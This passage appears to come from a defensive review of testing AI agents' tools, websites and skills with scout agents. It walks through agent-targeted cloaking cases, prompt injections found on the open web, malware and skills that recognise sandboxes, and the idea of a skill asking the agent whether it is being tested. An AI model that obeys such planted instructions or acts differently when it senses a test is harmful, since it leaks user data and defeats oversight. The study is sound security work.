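| Germline execution with one copy that receives all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
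| Full germline execution | 0 |

The fresh process removes data left over from earlier calls, but it can still mix two documents from the same call. Giving destinations separate copies prevents this.

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the zero is less persuasive than their proof that the method works for any hidden code. The proof assumes that the copies can communicate only through the broker, that the template contains no user data, and that the operating system, the broker and the labels are all correct. The method also treats the ordinary details of a call, such as a tool's name and its arguments, as public. If the agent types a password into an ordinary argument instead of passing it as labelled data, the method doesn't protect it.

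The proof also does not cover timing. Hidden code could send information by varying how long a task takes, and another copy could measure the delay. Running the copies one after another reduced this leak from as much as 47.7 bits per second to at most 0.61. At that rate, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take about three and a half minutes of continuous use.

Calls that needed a single copy took 10–49 milliseconds. In a separate test, four existing servers gave their usual results in 780 calls, except for the time reported by a clock. Their median response times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, a small delay for an agent that spends seconds choosing its next action. The larger burden is probably labelling data and deciding what each destination may receive. Tools that keep information in memory between calls also need changes, because the system deletes each copy.

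Remote servers are again harder because the system can't copy a program that runs on someone else's machine. Instead, it assumes that every reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to see. This is safe but restrictive. In one test with a harmless remote tool, the system blocked all three of the agent's attempts to publish something, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

Germline execution doesn't need a scout to find the hidden code, which makes it useful against code that stays dormant during testing. But it limits only where data can go, so a tool could still return false results or tell a permitted service to delete something. It probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails, since Postmark had to receive each email to send it, and the extra recipient was part of the same request. It would have kept the package from adding anything else, such as a password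 from an earlier call. To stop the blind copies, the company would have needed a separate rule that emails may go only to the recipients the agent chose.

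## Websites: whether a scout sees what the next visitor sees

The owner of a remote tool server can change the program after the scout leaves. A website's owner can also send two visitors different pages at the same moment. Scouting a website therefore assumes that the scout receives the same page that the deployed agent, or the person it works for, would receive at the same address.

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors at the same address. Site owners have long used it against search engines and phishing investigators. The simplest version relies on the User-Agent string, a line of text that page requests normally include and in which the visitor's software identifies itself. When ChatGPT opens a page for a user, this string contains "ChatGPT-User", and a site can respond with a different page. The user sees only ChatGPT's answer and has no reason to suspect that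 the page was different.

### Two demonstrations

In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX describes posting five invented CVs for an invented job. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the site showed AI visitors a CV with grander job titles and more leadership experience than the one it showed people. Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model read the CVs that people saw, it scored her 26 and ranked her last, while the other four scores stayed the same. The altered CV contained no instructions, so a scout looking for prompt injection would have found nothing wrong with it.

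A site can also show an outright attack only to agents. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a small internal site that showed people ordinary programming documentation but showed agents a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret key from the user's machine. The attack worked on a coding agent with each of the three models he tried. Those models are now more than a year old, and he doesn't report how many attempts he made, so the test shows that such a site is possible but not how often current agents would fall for it.

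A scout sent to this site would discover the attack only if the site identified it as an agent. If the site misclassified it as a person, the scout would see harmless documentation, and the deployed agent would still get the request for the key.

### How PARALLAX compares pages

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often real sites treat agents differently. Opening a page once as a browser and once as an agent, then comparing the text, can overstate cloaking because pages also change by themselves, for example when a news site rotates its headlines. This comparison flagged 7.7 to 8.9 percent of sites when one visitor declared an AI name, but most of that was ordinary change, since it flagged 7.2 percent even when both visitors were the same browser.

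The researchers' system, PARALLAX, measures the ordinary change and subtracts it. It visits each page as follows:

1. It opens the page as Chrome.
2. Over the next minute or so, it opens the page under 15 other identities in random order. At a random point among these visits, it opens the page as Chrome again.
3. It opens the page as Chrome one last time.

All these visits use the same software and network connection. The identities differ from Chrome only in the name they declare, except for one that requests a simplified text format.

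To compare two copies of a page, PARALLAX lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each. The difference between copies A and B is:

**δ(A, B) = 1 − (sequences found in both copies ÷ sequences found in either copy)**

Identical texts have a difference of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a difference of 1. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and P is the copy sent to the agent, the displacement Δ is:

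**Δ = min[δ(C₁, P), δ(C₂, P)] − δ(C₁, C₂)**

Displacement is the difference between the agent's copy and the Chrome copy closer to it, minus the difference between the two Chrome copies. Suppose a news page's Chrome copies differ by 0.10 because a headline changed. If the agent's copy differs from them by 0.40 and 0.35, the displacement is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The threshold in the main test was 0.05, so PARALLAX would flag the page. If the agent's copy differed by only 0.12 and 0.09, the displacement would be −0.01 and PARALLAX would not flag the page.

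Adding one sentence to a long article barely changes its displacement, even if the sentence is an instruction to steal a password. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear only in the agent's copy, including text that a browser wouldn't display. It subtracts the number of words that normally change between Chrome copies, and flags the page if either the displacement or the remaining word count is too high.

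The Chrome visit in the middle checks for false alarms. Since it is another browser visit, any flag on it must be a mistake. Chen and colleagues used half the sites to choose thresholds that would flag this visit on at most 1 percent of sites. On the other half, the false alarm rate was 0.9 percent.

In another test, PARALLAX checked 1,480 pages made from 40 real articles, with text cut, replaced or added for AI visitors only. It found 97 percent of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. Displacement alone would have found 25 percent. PARALLAX was weakest on small cuts, finding 42 percent of them.

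### Refusals and altered pages

In October 2026, the researchers ran PARALLAX on a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. Many of these don't serve ordinary web pages or belong to the same site as another domain, which left 4,705 sites to compare. The results for some of the identities were:

| Declared identity | Sites that refused the visitor | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
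| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |

A visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on about 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Only the name had changed, so the name mattered. But sites refused a visitor that called itself Googlebot about as often, which suggests that many of them reject any visitor using a well-known bot's name unless it can prove its identity.

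Altered pages were much rarer, and most weren't specific to AI. The unknown bot got altered pages on 2.9 percent of sites, only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below the rates for the AI names. Some of the differences had technical causes. For example, a site that normally runs code in the visitor's browser to assemble its pages may send crawlers a finished copy, because many crawlers can't run that code.

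When Chen and colleagues revisited the sites four or five days later, 98.6 percent of the refusals of AI names and 90 percent of the alterations recurred. The visitor's network made more difference than the delay. The share of sites that refused ChatGPT-User was 21 percent from a university network, 16 percent from a home connection and 12 percent from an Australian data centre, though the last two tests covered only home pages, on a smaller sample. A scout on an office network may therefore get a different response than an agent deployed in a data centre would.

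Such refusals were less common on less popular sites. Of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 8 to 11 percent refused the names that AI companies use when opening pages for users.

### When a site refuses only the scout

A site can check whether a visitor that calls itself Claude-User belongs to Anthropic, because the company publishes the network addresses its software uses. The researchers couldn't send requests from those addresses, so they asked Anthropic's page-fetching tool to open 326 pages, including 180 that had refused the requests they sent under the name Claude-User.

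Anthropic's tool received 77 percent of the pages that sites had refused to give the copy. It declined to open another 14 percent because of the sites' rules or opt-out requests, and the sites blocked it on only 2 percent. Most of these sites therefore admitted Claude but not another program using its name. The researchers didn't repeat the test with OpenAI's tool, so the 77 percent figure may not apply to ChatGPT.

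One common reason a scout doesn't see what the next visitor sees is that the site refuses the scout but admits the visitor. Suppose a company builds its own scout and has it declare the same name as the company's deployed agent, Claude. The site might still refuse the scout and later admit Claude. The scout would then have learned nothing about the page Claude will read, so the operator should record the page as untested, not as safe or malicious.

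The operator can't reliably predict refusals from a site's published rules, either. Many sites have a robots.txt file listing the automated visitors they don't want, but 88 percent of the refusals that AI page-fetching tools met came from sites whose robots.txt didn't exclude them. Three-quarters of all refusals of AI names came from sites that use Cloudflare or Akamai, which deliver web pages and filter traffic for other organisations.

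A scout would get into many of these sites if it identified itself as a browser. From the university network, 61 percent of the refusals disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. Besides the ethical question of whether a scout may misstate its identity, there is a practical problem. The scout then sees the page meant for people, which may not be the one meant for agents.

### Text that only agents receive

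PARALLAX can show that a page differs, but not whether the difference matters. A language model checked the text that only agents had received and marked 177 sites as possibly containing advertising or messages for AI. On most of these sites, the text turned out to be a notice about blocked access or a request to sign in. Chen and colleagues reviewed the text by hand and found four sites that sent agents messages addressed to AI systems without showing them to browsers.

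These four cases make up fewer than one in a thousand of the sites tested, and none was an obvious attack. Two sites served documentation for coding agents, and a third served an introduction to its documentation for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI visitors pages with a bank's sponsored copy, which neither Chrome nor Googlebot received.

The researchers don't name the publisher in their results, but they link the finding to a report about Time magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how Time works with the advertising technology company Mobian to produce text-only copies of its pages for AI systems, with added advertisements written as questions and answers. Ally Bank was one of the first buyers. The advertisements name the advertiser and carry the label "sponsored content".

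In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages he checked. They came before the article and made up 41 to 70 percent of the data on those pages. One ad answered a question someone might well put to a chatbot, which online banks charge no cash-machine fees, and named the advertiser first. Lane points out that AI systems often split a long page into pieces and retrieve only the relevant ones, so a system could pick up the bank's claims without the advertising label at the top. According to Fast Company Middle East, no settled standard requires AI systems to recognise such a label or pass it on to the user.

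A scout that checked only for password theft would approve these pages. But if the deployed agent's job was to recommend a bank, its user would probably want to know that the agent had read an advertisement that human visitors never see.

Lane's first attempt also shows how a test can produce a convincing but false result. Time appeared to refuse ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, and Lane worked out a plausible business reason for it. When he sent the same names from a different program, Time served both of them pages with advertisements. He concluded that Time had refused the first program because the declared name didn't match the way the program set up its connection, not because of a policy on AI agents.

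Most text aimed at AI is much easier to find, because sites show it to everyone. Chen and colleagues searched the pages sent to AI visitors for phrases typical of messages to AI. They found such phrases on 77 sites, 76 of which sent browsers the same text. Of the domains that returned a web page, 17 percent also had a public file called llms.txt, meant to help language models use the site. About 70 sites used the file to influence what a model said, for instance by telling it how to describe the company or which products to recommend.

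### How altered pages change answers

The researchers then tested whether these differences affected what users would be told. Six language models summarised pages and answered a question about what each site offered, using the agent's copy and two browser copies. The sample contained 331 altered pages and 38 refusals. Another model judged whether the answers would give a user materially different information.

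Even two browser copies of the same page led to materially different answers in up to 25 percent of cases, because the page had changed or the model had chosen different details. Refusals raised this rate by 83 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. Pages with missing text raised it by 61 to 78 points, and pages with replaced text by 31 to 60.

The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones might handle some pages better. But much of the effect came from missing information, which a better model couldn't recover from the page. The refusal figures probably also include models honestly reporting that they couldn't open the page, which gives the user different information from other refusals.

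Instructions in llms.txt files had a smaller effect. The models answered 118 questions on 59 sites, with and without the relevant instruction. The instruction raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 50.0 to 56.9 percent. When the researchers warned the models not to trust text from websites, the share still rose from 46.8 to 53.5 percent, so the warning didn't reduce the instruction's influence by much.

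### Hostile text on the open web

Chen and colleagues chose sites by popularity, but operators are most likely to need a scout for unfamiliar sites. Their finding that hidden substitution was rare on popular sites in October 2026 is weak evidence about sites built to attack agents.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched the wider web for prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they checked pages at 1.2 billion addresses archived by Common Crawl for thousands of suspicious phrases. After excluding harmless matches, such as articles about prompt injection, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, separate sites), because some sites repeated the same text on many pages.

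Two search engines for internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some fell into more than one group:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
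| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing information | 13 |

Many of these injections were attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away, and very few were attempts at theft. They rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2 to 1.1 percent.

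Google's search of Common Crawl likewise found mostly crude attempts. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) looked at headers, the technical information that comes with a web page but that browsers don't display. Among 217 million responses, she found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, including 30 injection attempts. Her employer, Signals Corps, later read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

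Some attempts are more serious. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases, including pages with instructions for agents to delete a database or send money. Of the injections it detected, 28.6 percent were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2 percent to destroy data. Unit 42 didn't publish the total, so these percentages don't show how common such attacks are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

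The Common Crawl searches could find only text that sites had shown to Common Crawl's crawler. If a site attacks only visitors named ChatGPT-User, the archive will contain its harmless page. The archive may also lack many sites. In the PARALLAX test, 25 percent of the popular sites refused a visitor that declared the crawler's name, though they may refuse the real crawler less often. Neither the archive searches nor the PARALLAX study measured how often hostile sites attack only agents.

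### Making the scout's visit match

The best way to make the two visits match is to send a second copy of the deployed agent as the scout, on the same kind of network and under the same declared name. If the deployed agent is a commercial product and sites can verify its identity, the scout should be the same product.

The scout also has to convert web pages to text in the same way as the next visitor. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council page about bin collections. The text-extraction software dropped two and passed the other four to the model as if they were ordinary parts of the page. A person saw that the service cost £52, while the model also received an instruction to say it was free. A scout with different extraction software might have received all six instructions or none from the same page.

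Matching the visits shows the operator what the deployed agent is likely to receive, but not whether people receive the same thing. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services check this by also opening pages as a browser and flagging text that appears only in the agent's copy. A scout's operator could do the same, with at least two browser visits to measure how much the page normally changes between visits. This check would have revealed Time's advertisements and Natalie Carter's improved CV. It wouldn't detect a hostile page that the site shows to everyone, and comparing only text would miss a changed image or link.

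If the task only requires reading, the operator can give the deployed agent the copy that the scout tested, much like pinning a software package. The agent then doesn't need to visit the site, so the site can't send it anything else. This doesn't work if the agent has to sign in, fill in a form or get information that changes by the minute. In those cases the agent must visit the site, which can still treat it differently from the scout if it can tell them apart.

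## How the inspected party recognises its inspector

A website that can tell a scout from the deployed agent can behave well towards the scout and attack the agent. A tool server can do the same, and a skill can check where it is running before it does anything harmful. This leads to an argument that scouting defeats itself:

1. A scout differs from the deployed agent in ways that the inspected party can observe.
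2. The inspected party can notice these differences cheaply.
3. It gains by behaving well whenever it notices them.
4. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about a capable attacker.

There is little direct evidence on how often scout agents are recognised. But malware authors have been trying to recognise sandboxes since at least 2007, and the owners of fraudulent websites do the same with crawlers, so researchers have had time to measure how well it works.

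### What gives an inspector away

Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011) report in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* that their laboratory opened Anubis, a free public sandbox, in February 2007. That September, a tool for disguising programs came out with advertised "anti-Anubis" features. Over the next few years, the laboratory found malware that recognised Anubis by its user name, serial numbers, network address or speed, among other things.

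Most of the signals that give away a sandbox or a crawler are of five kinds:

| Signal | Example | What a scout's operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | A crawler identifies itself as Googlebot | Use the deployed agent's name |
| Network address | Requests come from a security company | Use the deployed agent's network |
| Software traits | The machine shows signs of monitoring software | Copy the deployed agent's setup and record from outside |
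| Missing history of use | The machine has no documents or saved logins | Add realistic fake ones |
| Timing | Monitoring slows the machine down | Use lighter monitoring |

Removing every difference between a virtual machine and a real one is probably impossible. Lindorfer and colleagues cite an earlier argument that nobody can build a completely undetectable virtual machine, particularly if the programs inside it can check a clock on the internet.

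A scout is easier to disguise than a crawler that looks for phishing pages, though, because it only has to pass for another AI agent, not for a person with a person's browser and home connection. Its operator can use a copy of the deployed agent on the same kind of machine. The operator can also easily avoid some differences between the two, such as the label that MCPShield puts on its trial calls.

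A scout also differs from a deployed agent in that it has no real data, its operator is recording it, and it usually hasn't done any work before. The lack of real data may be hard to notice, because a fake password can look genuine until someone tries it, and trying it sets off an alarm. A missing history is harder to disguise, because the deployed agent may have months of email and half-finished projects, while the scout may have only a folder with one sample document.

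The inspected party has more clues when it runs on the scout's machine. A skill's scripts can examine that whole machine, but a remote server or a website receives only the scout's requests.

### The price of a check

Website owners can buy software that recognises inspectors. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), obtained the ten cloaking packages most discussed on underground forums. Prices ranged from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated packages all checked the visitor's network address, its declared name and the page it had come from.

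Four of the packages included a list of inspectors' addresses, so their buyers didn't have to compile one. Three of the lists came from the same subscription service, which charged $350 a year for 54,166 addresses, mostly of search engines' crawlers, and updated them twice a day. The fourth list covered 51.7 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations, including 30 security companies.

Lists like these make a known inspector easy to recognise, but they may not help with a new one. Invernizzi and colleagues' own crawlers visited sites that used the subscription service, but the service never identified them, possibly because they made too few visits. A company that occasionally sends a scout from its ordinary network might also go unnoticed, though a commercial service that tests thousands of servers from the same few addresses probably wouldn't.

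Public sandboxes are especially exposed because anyone can submit a program that collects identifying details about the sandbox and sends them to the program's author. Lindorfer and colleagues warn that private sandboxes have a similar problem if they allow internet access, since sandbox operators share suspicious files.

### Whether good behaviour pays

In *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues measured how much cloaking helps phishing sites. With PayPal's permission, they put 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing sites on new domains. Some used simple cloaking, which hid the phishing page from visitors with the wrong location, device type or browser behaviour. The researchers reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and recorded when the major browsers began to block them.

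The slides of a SecWeb keynote compare the results with and without cloaking:

| | Sites with cloaking | Sites without cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers reached the phishing page | 61.4% | 97.4% |
| At least one browser blocked the site | 23.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time until blocking | 238 minutes | 126 minutes |

Cloaking roughly halved a site's chance of being blocked and nearly doubled the time it took to block one. But crawlers still reached most of the cloaked pages, and about half of the sites without cloaking also escaped blocking, so recognising the inspector only partly explains why sites weren't blocked.

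These rates come from tests in 2018, and the anti-phishing organisations improved their methods after the researchers told them the results. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues later proposed measuring blocklists continuously, because nobody had systematically tracked how well the lists handled evasive sites over time.

Cloaking is also more common where there is more to gain from it. Invernizzi and colleagues checked 135,577 search results and advertisements for terms that attract fraud, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. They found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7 percent of the search results and 4.9 percent of the advertisements.

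The most recent large measurement here for malware is by Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*. They ran 183,340 Windows programs, most of them malware, and looked for 53 known ways of hindering this kind of analysis. The share of malware using at least one rose from 32 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2020. Among harmless programs, the share was 8 percent.

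The 40 percent figure overstates how much malware can recognise a sandbox, because some of the 53 methods only make a program harder to study, for instance by erasing part of it from memory. The figure could also miss some malware that does recognise sandboxes, because the researchers looked only for already published methods. Still, most of the malware used none of the known methods, even though sandboxes had been in wide use for more than a decade.

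The researchers also tested whether the most common checks affected what a program did. They ran 10,000 programs twice, changing the result of one check between runs. Programs that looked for a debugger, a tool for examining running programs, behaved the same way both times in only 4 percent of cases. But four other supposed checks made no difference in about 92 percent of cases. Ordinary software uses these four for innocent purposes, such as placing a menu next to the mouse pointer, so the researchers left them out of their totals.

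### Why avoiding containers loses victims

Many deployed agents run in containers or virtual machines too, so an attacker who avoids all such machines loses victims. There is some evidence that malware authors have responded to the same problem.

In 2016 and 2017, the evasion method that Maffia and colleagues saw most often was a check for one type of virtual machine. It fell to eighth place in 2018, and by 2020 it wasn't in the top 20. The researchers suggest that companies had moved so many of their servers to virtual machines that avoiding them no longer made sense.

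A site that used the large address list in *Cloak of Visibility* to avoid inspectors today would likewise avoid many of the AI agents it wanted to attack. About 12 million of the list's addresses belonged to hosting companies. Few people browse the web from a hosting company's network, but deployed AI agents often do.

This evidence is indirect. Maffia and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and nobody has shown that attackers who target AI agents make the same choice. Evasion as a whole also became more common over those years, because malware authors used other methods more, especially checks for debuggers. Few ordinary users run a debugger, so malware that avoids debuggers loses few victims. A scout's container may therefore be less likely to give it away than a trait that real agents rarely have, such as an empty mailbox.

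### Comparing runs on different machines

Another response is to let the inspected party notice the differences and then look for changes in its behaviour. If a program is active on one machine and idle on another, the operator can tell that some difference between the machines affects its behaviour, even without knowing which one.

Lindorfer and colleagues built a system called Disarm to do this. It works as follows:

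1. It runs the program three times in each of four sandboxes, which differ in their monitoring software, Windows setup or language.
2. It lists the lasting changes and network connections from each run, and removes differences with innocent causes, such as user names and random file names.
3. It compares the lists from every pair of runs. The difference is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
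4. It subtracts the variation between runs in the same sandbox from the variation between sandboxes.

If D(i, j) is the greatest difference between a run in sandbox i and a run in sandbox j, and d(i) is the greatest difference between two runs in sandbox i, the score E is:

**E = the largest value of D(i, j) − max[d(i), d(j)] for any two sandboxes**

Suppose a program's runs differ by up to 0.10 within one sandbox and 0.05 within another, but by up to 0.70 between the two. The score is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. This is above the threshold of 0.4 that Disarm used, so Disarm would flag the program.

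The subtraction matters because about a quarter of the malware made different lasting changes from one run to the next in the same sandbox. In a test on 1,686 malware samples, Disarm flagged 431, or 26 percent. It would have flagged 59 percent if it had counted any lasting difference between sandboxes.

A program can behave differently across sandboxes without evading monitoring. The researchers examined a smaller set of 185 samples by hand and found 43 that behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Of these, 23 were evading the monitoring, while the other 20 depended on something missing from some of the sandboxes, such as particular software or an English version of Windows. Similarly, a skill might stay idle in a test only because it needs an account that the scout doesn't have.

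Disarm can't detect a program that recognises all four sandboxes. Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014), in *BareCloud*, therefore added a physical computer with no monitoring software on it. They recorded its network traffic from outside and checked its disk for changes after each run. They also gave their machines saved logins, a browser history and documents to make them look used. They report that this revealed additional behaviour, but they don't say how much.

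Their system compares the physical computer with three sandboxes. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the differences between the computer and each sandbox, the overall score is:

**score = √[(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) ÷ 3]**

The researchers tried different thresholds on 111 evasive programs and 119 others. At 0.84, the system raised no false alarms but detected only 40 percent of the evasive programs. The formula partly explains the misses. A program that behaved completely differently in one sandbox and identically in the other two would score 0.58, and one that did this in two sandboxes would score 0.82, both below the threshold. The false alarm rate may be slightly higher on other programs, because the researchers chose the threshold using these same ones.

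The system then analysed 110,005 recent samples and flagged 5,835 (5 percent). Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes to the physical computer but not to any of the three sandboxes. An operator with only the sandboxes would probably have had no lasting changes to compare. Ether, one of the three sandboxes, was built to be undetectable, yet 4,562 of the flagged samples made no lasting changes there.

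Comparison also works on websites. Invernizzi and colleagues opened each page as 11 different visitors, including desktop browsers, phones and a simple robot, on home, mobile and data-centre networks. Their system correctly classified 95.5 percent of 94,946 pages whose status they already knew, with a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent. No single type of visitor or comparison detected every kind of cloaking. PARALLAX later applied much the same idea to AI visitors.

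Comparing behaviour across machines has the most evidence behind it of all the replies to the self-defeat argument. A clean result from one sandbox is weak evidence about an attacker who checks for sandboxes, but to go unnoticed in a comparison, the attacker has to behave the same way on every machine. Comparisons with scout agents would probably need more runs than Disarm's three per sandbox, because an agent may choose different actions each time even with a harmless skill.

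### Hiding as a warning sign

Comparison can also reveal an attempt to hide, which is itself a reason for suspicion. *MalGene* (Kirat and Vigna, 2015) extends this with a method for automatically extracting a signature of the evasion.

Finding a check in a program is weaker evidence than seeing its behaviour change. In Maffia and colleagues' data, evasion methods were about five times as common in malware as in harmless programs. But if only one program in a hundred were malicious, about 95 percent of the programs that used such methods would be harmless. Game companies, for example, use some of the same techniques to protect their software against piracy. An operator who finds a check should therefore test further before concluding that it is part of an attack.

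### Conditions in agent skills

Agent skills can check for a sandbox in much the same way as malware does, because their scripts run on the tester's machine. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills by running suspicious ones in containers. They acknowledge that a sophisticated skill could detect the container and not run its malicious code. Their paper mentions countermeasures but doesn't describe any.

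Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. Two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that the runs hadn't confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2 percent of those 413 contained a dormant trigger, a condition for harmful behaviour that the test hadn't met. Some skills waited as long as a day, and others needed administrator rights, a particular kind of machine or several sessions.

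If the same share applied to all 4,130 skills, about 3,850 would contain dormant triggers. The researchers call these skills only potential threats, because they couldn't confirm what the skills would do without longer monitoring.

A condition that triggers malicious behaviour may not be meant to detect a sandbox. One confirmed malicious skill, Stealth Ops, downloaded a second program only if it had administrator rights on a production server outside working hours. These conditions would prevent the download in most sandboxes, but the skill's author may just have wanted a valuable machine at a time when nobody was watching. The operator of an ordinary scout would see the same clean result whatever the author's reason.

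Only 25 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills disguised their code or concealed instructions in places such as comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that evasion is less necessary for malicious skills because users already give them broad privileges. The skills also didn't have to pass an inspection, because the two marketplaces didn't vet what they listed.

The sample of 157 skills is biased because it couldn't include any that recognised the container and did nothing. If marketplaces start running every skill before listing it, skill authors will have more reason to look for signs of a test.

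### Asking the agent

Because an agent usually follows a skill's instructions, the skill's author could use them to ask the agent whether its surroundings look like a test. The agent knows its task and can look through the files, so it might notice that the only document is a sample, or that a company's entire correspondence dates from the same morning. A programmer would have to write a separate check for each of these clues in an ordinary program.

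Liu and colleagues don't report any skills that do this, so there is no measured success rate. The agent could refuse to answer or guess wrong. If a deployed agent mistook real work for a test, the attacker would lose a victim.

The question would also leave evidence, because it has to reach the agent as text, which the operator can log even if the skill generates it during the run. A document formatter has little reason to include a question about whether it is being tested, although some legitimate skills for software developers may need to distinguish a test system from a live one.

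For skills, the best-supported countermeasure is to read the package first and then create the conditions it checks for, as SkillSentry does. Without that first reading, SkillSentry missed nearly all the harmful skills. Reading the package can't help if the check runs on a remote server whose code the operator can't read.

### Unannounced repeats and shared traits

An operator can also send different scouts at unpredictable times, which in theory makes it risky for a malicious server to attack any visitor. Suppose one in twenty visitors is a scout that looks like the others and records any attack on it. If the server attacks 50 visitors, the chance that none of them is a scout is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The server's owner could reduce the risk by attacking fewer visitors, but would then gain less.

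There is less evidence for this reply than for comparison. Some attacks do need more than one visit. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 1.9 percent of the skills stored something harmful in one session and used it in a later one. But these studies didn't measure whether unannounced tests deter attackers. A single company would also rarely make up one in twenty of a server's visitors, so companies would have to share their results. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for websites, where ordinary users' browsers would report what they receive, but they note that this raises privacy concerns.

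Repeating a test or comparing results across scouts fails if all the scouts share a trait that identifies them as scouts. Disarm's four sandboxes had similar network connections, so malware that recognised the network could have stayed inactive in all of them, and Disarm would have found no difference. BareCloud's physical computer had no monitoring software, but it also had no user, so a program that waited for signs of one might never have started.

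An operator might send ten scouts with different models and networks but give each the same newly made folder of sample documents. An attacker who recognises the folder can behave well towards all ten, so the operator learns little more from ten clean reports than from one.

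## What a clean report is worth

Suppose a scout tries the document formatter and its log shows no sign of an attack. The operator still has to decide what that result proves, because a scout's log supports some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Example | How well a scout can support it |
|---|---|---|
| This harm happened | The fake password went to an unfamiliar server | Strongly, if a monitor outside the agent recorded it |
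| This component caused it | The password left because of the formatter | Strongly with control runs, weakly without them |
| No harm happened in this run | No password left the machine | Strongly, but only for this run and for what the monitor could see |
| The component is safe | The formatter will never steal a password | A clean run makes this more likely but can't establish it |

The last two are easy to confuse because a testing tool may report either as a "pass". Truong-Le and colleagues caution that one clean sandbox run isn't enough to call a skill harmless, and that their sandbox score isn't a probability. A skill's score of 27 out of 100 doesn't mean it has a 27 percent chance of being malicious. To estimate that chance, the operator needs to know how often the test is wrong and how common malicious skills are.

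### How much one run covers

One run usually triggers only a few of a component's behaviours, so path coverage is low. A formatter might handle five types of document, work differently when it finds a cloud account, and include a setup script that most users never need. A scout that formats one sample document covers only a small part of this. Testers of ordinary software can record which lines of code ran. Coverage of written instructions is harder to measure because an agent may interpret them differently each time, so the operator rarely knows how much a run covered. Poor coverage was the main reason SkillDetonate missed published malicious skills.

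Repeating the test helps if the harmful behaviour happens only some of the time, for example because the agent follows a malicious instruction in some runs and ignores it in others. After n clean runs, the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is:

**highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

After ten clean runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on a skill's rate of misbehaviour is 25.9 percent, so the skill could still misbehave in about one run out of four. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this figure to criticise the common rule that an agent may act without supervision after ten clean approvals. Getting the bound below 5 percent takes 59 clean runs, and below 1 percent takes 299.

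The formula assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the skill attacks only when it finds an account that the sandbox lacks, all 299 test runs will be clean.

### The search that confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues confirmed only a small share of suspicious skills as malicious. Static analysis flagged 4,287 of their 98,380 skills, and they ran each flagged skill several times with different inputs. The sandbox recorded a warning sign for 762 of them, such as a fake credential leaving the machine or a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers then compared each skill's code and log with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both independently judged this at least probable, and 157 skills met that standard.

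Most of the other 605 were harmless tools that do risky things for legitimate purposes, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Fewer contained dormant or unfinished code that did nothing malicious during the test. Even after the static filter, only about one in five sandbox alarms pointed to a confirmed attack.

The remaining 3,525 candidates set off no alarm, but that doesn't show they are safe. The researchers reviewed a sample of the unconfirmed candidates and judged only 4.9 percent to be legitimate security tools. Nearly all the others contained the dormant triggers described earlier.

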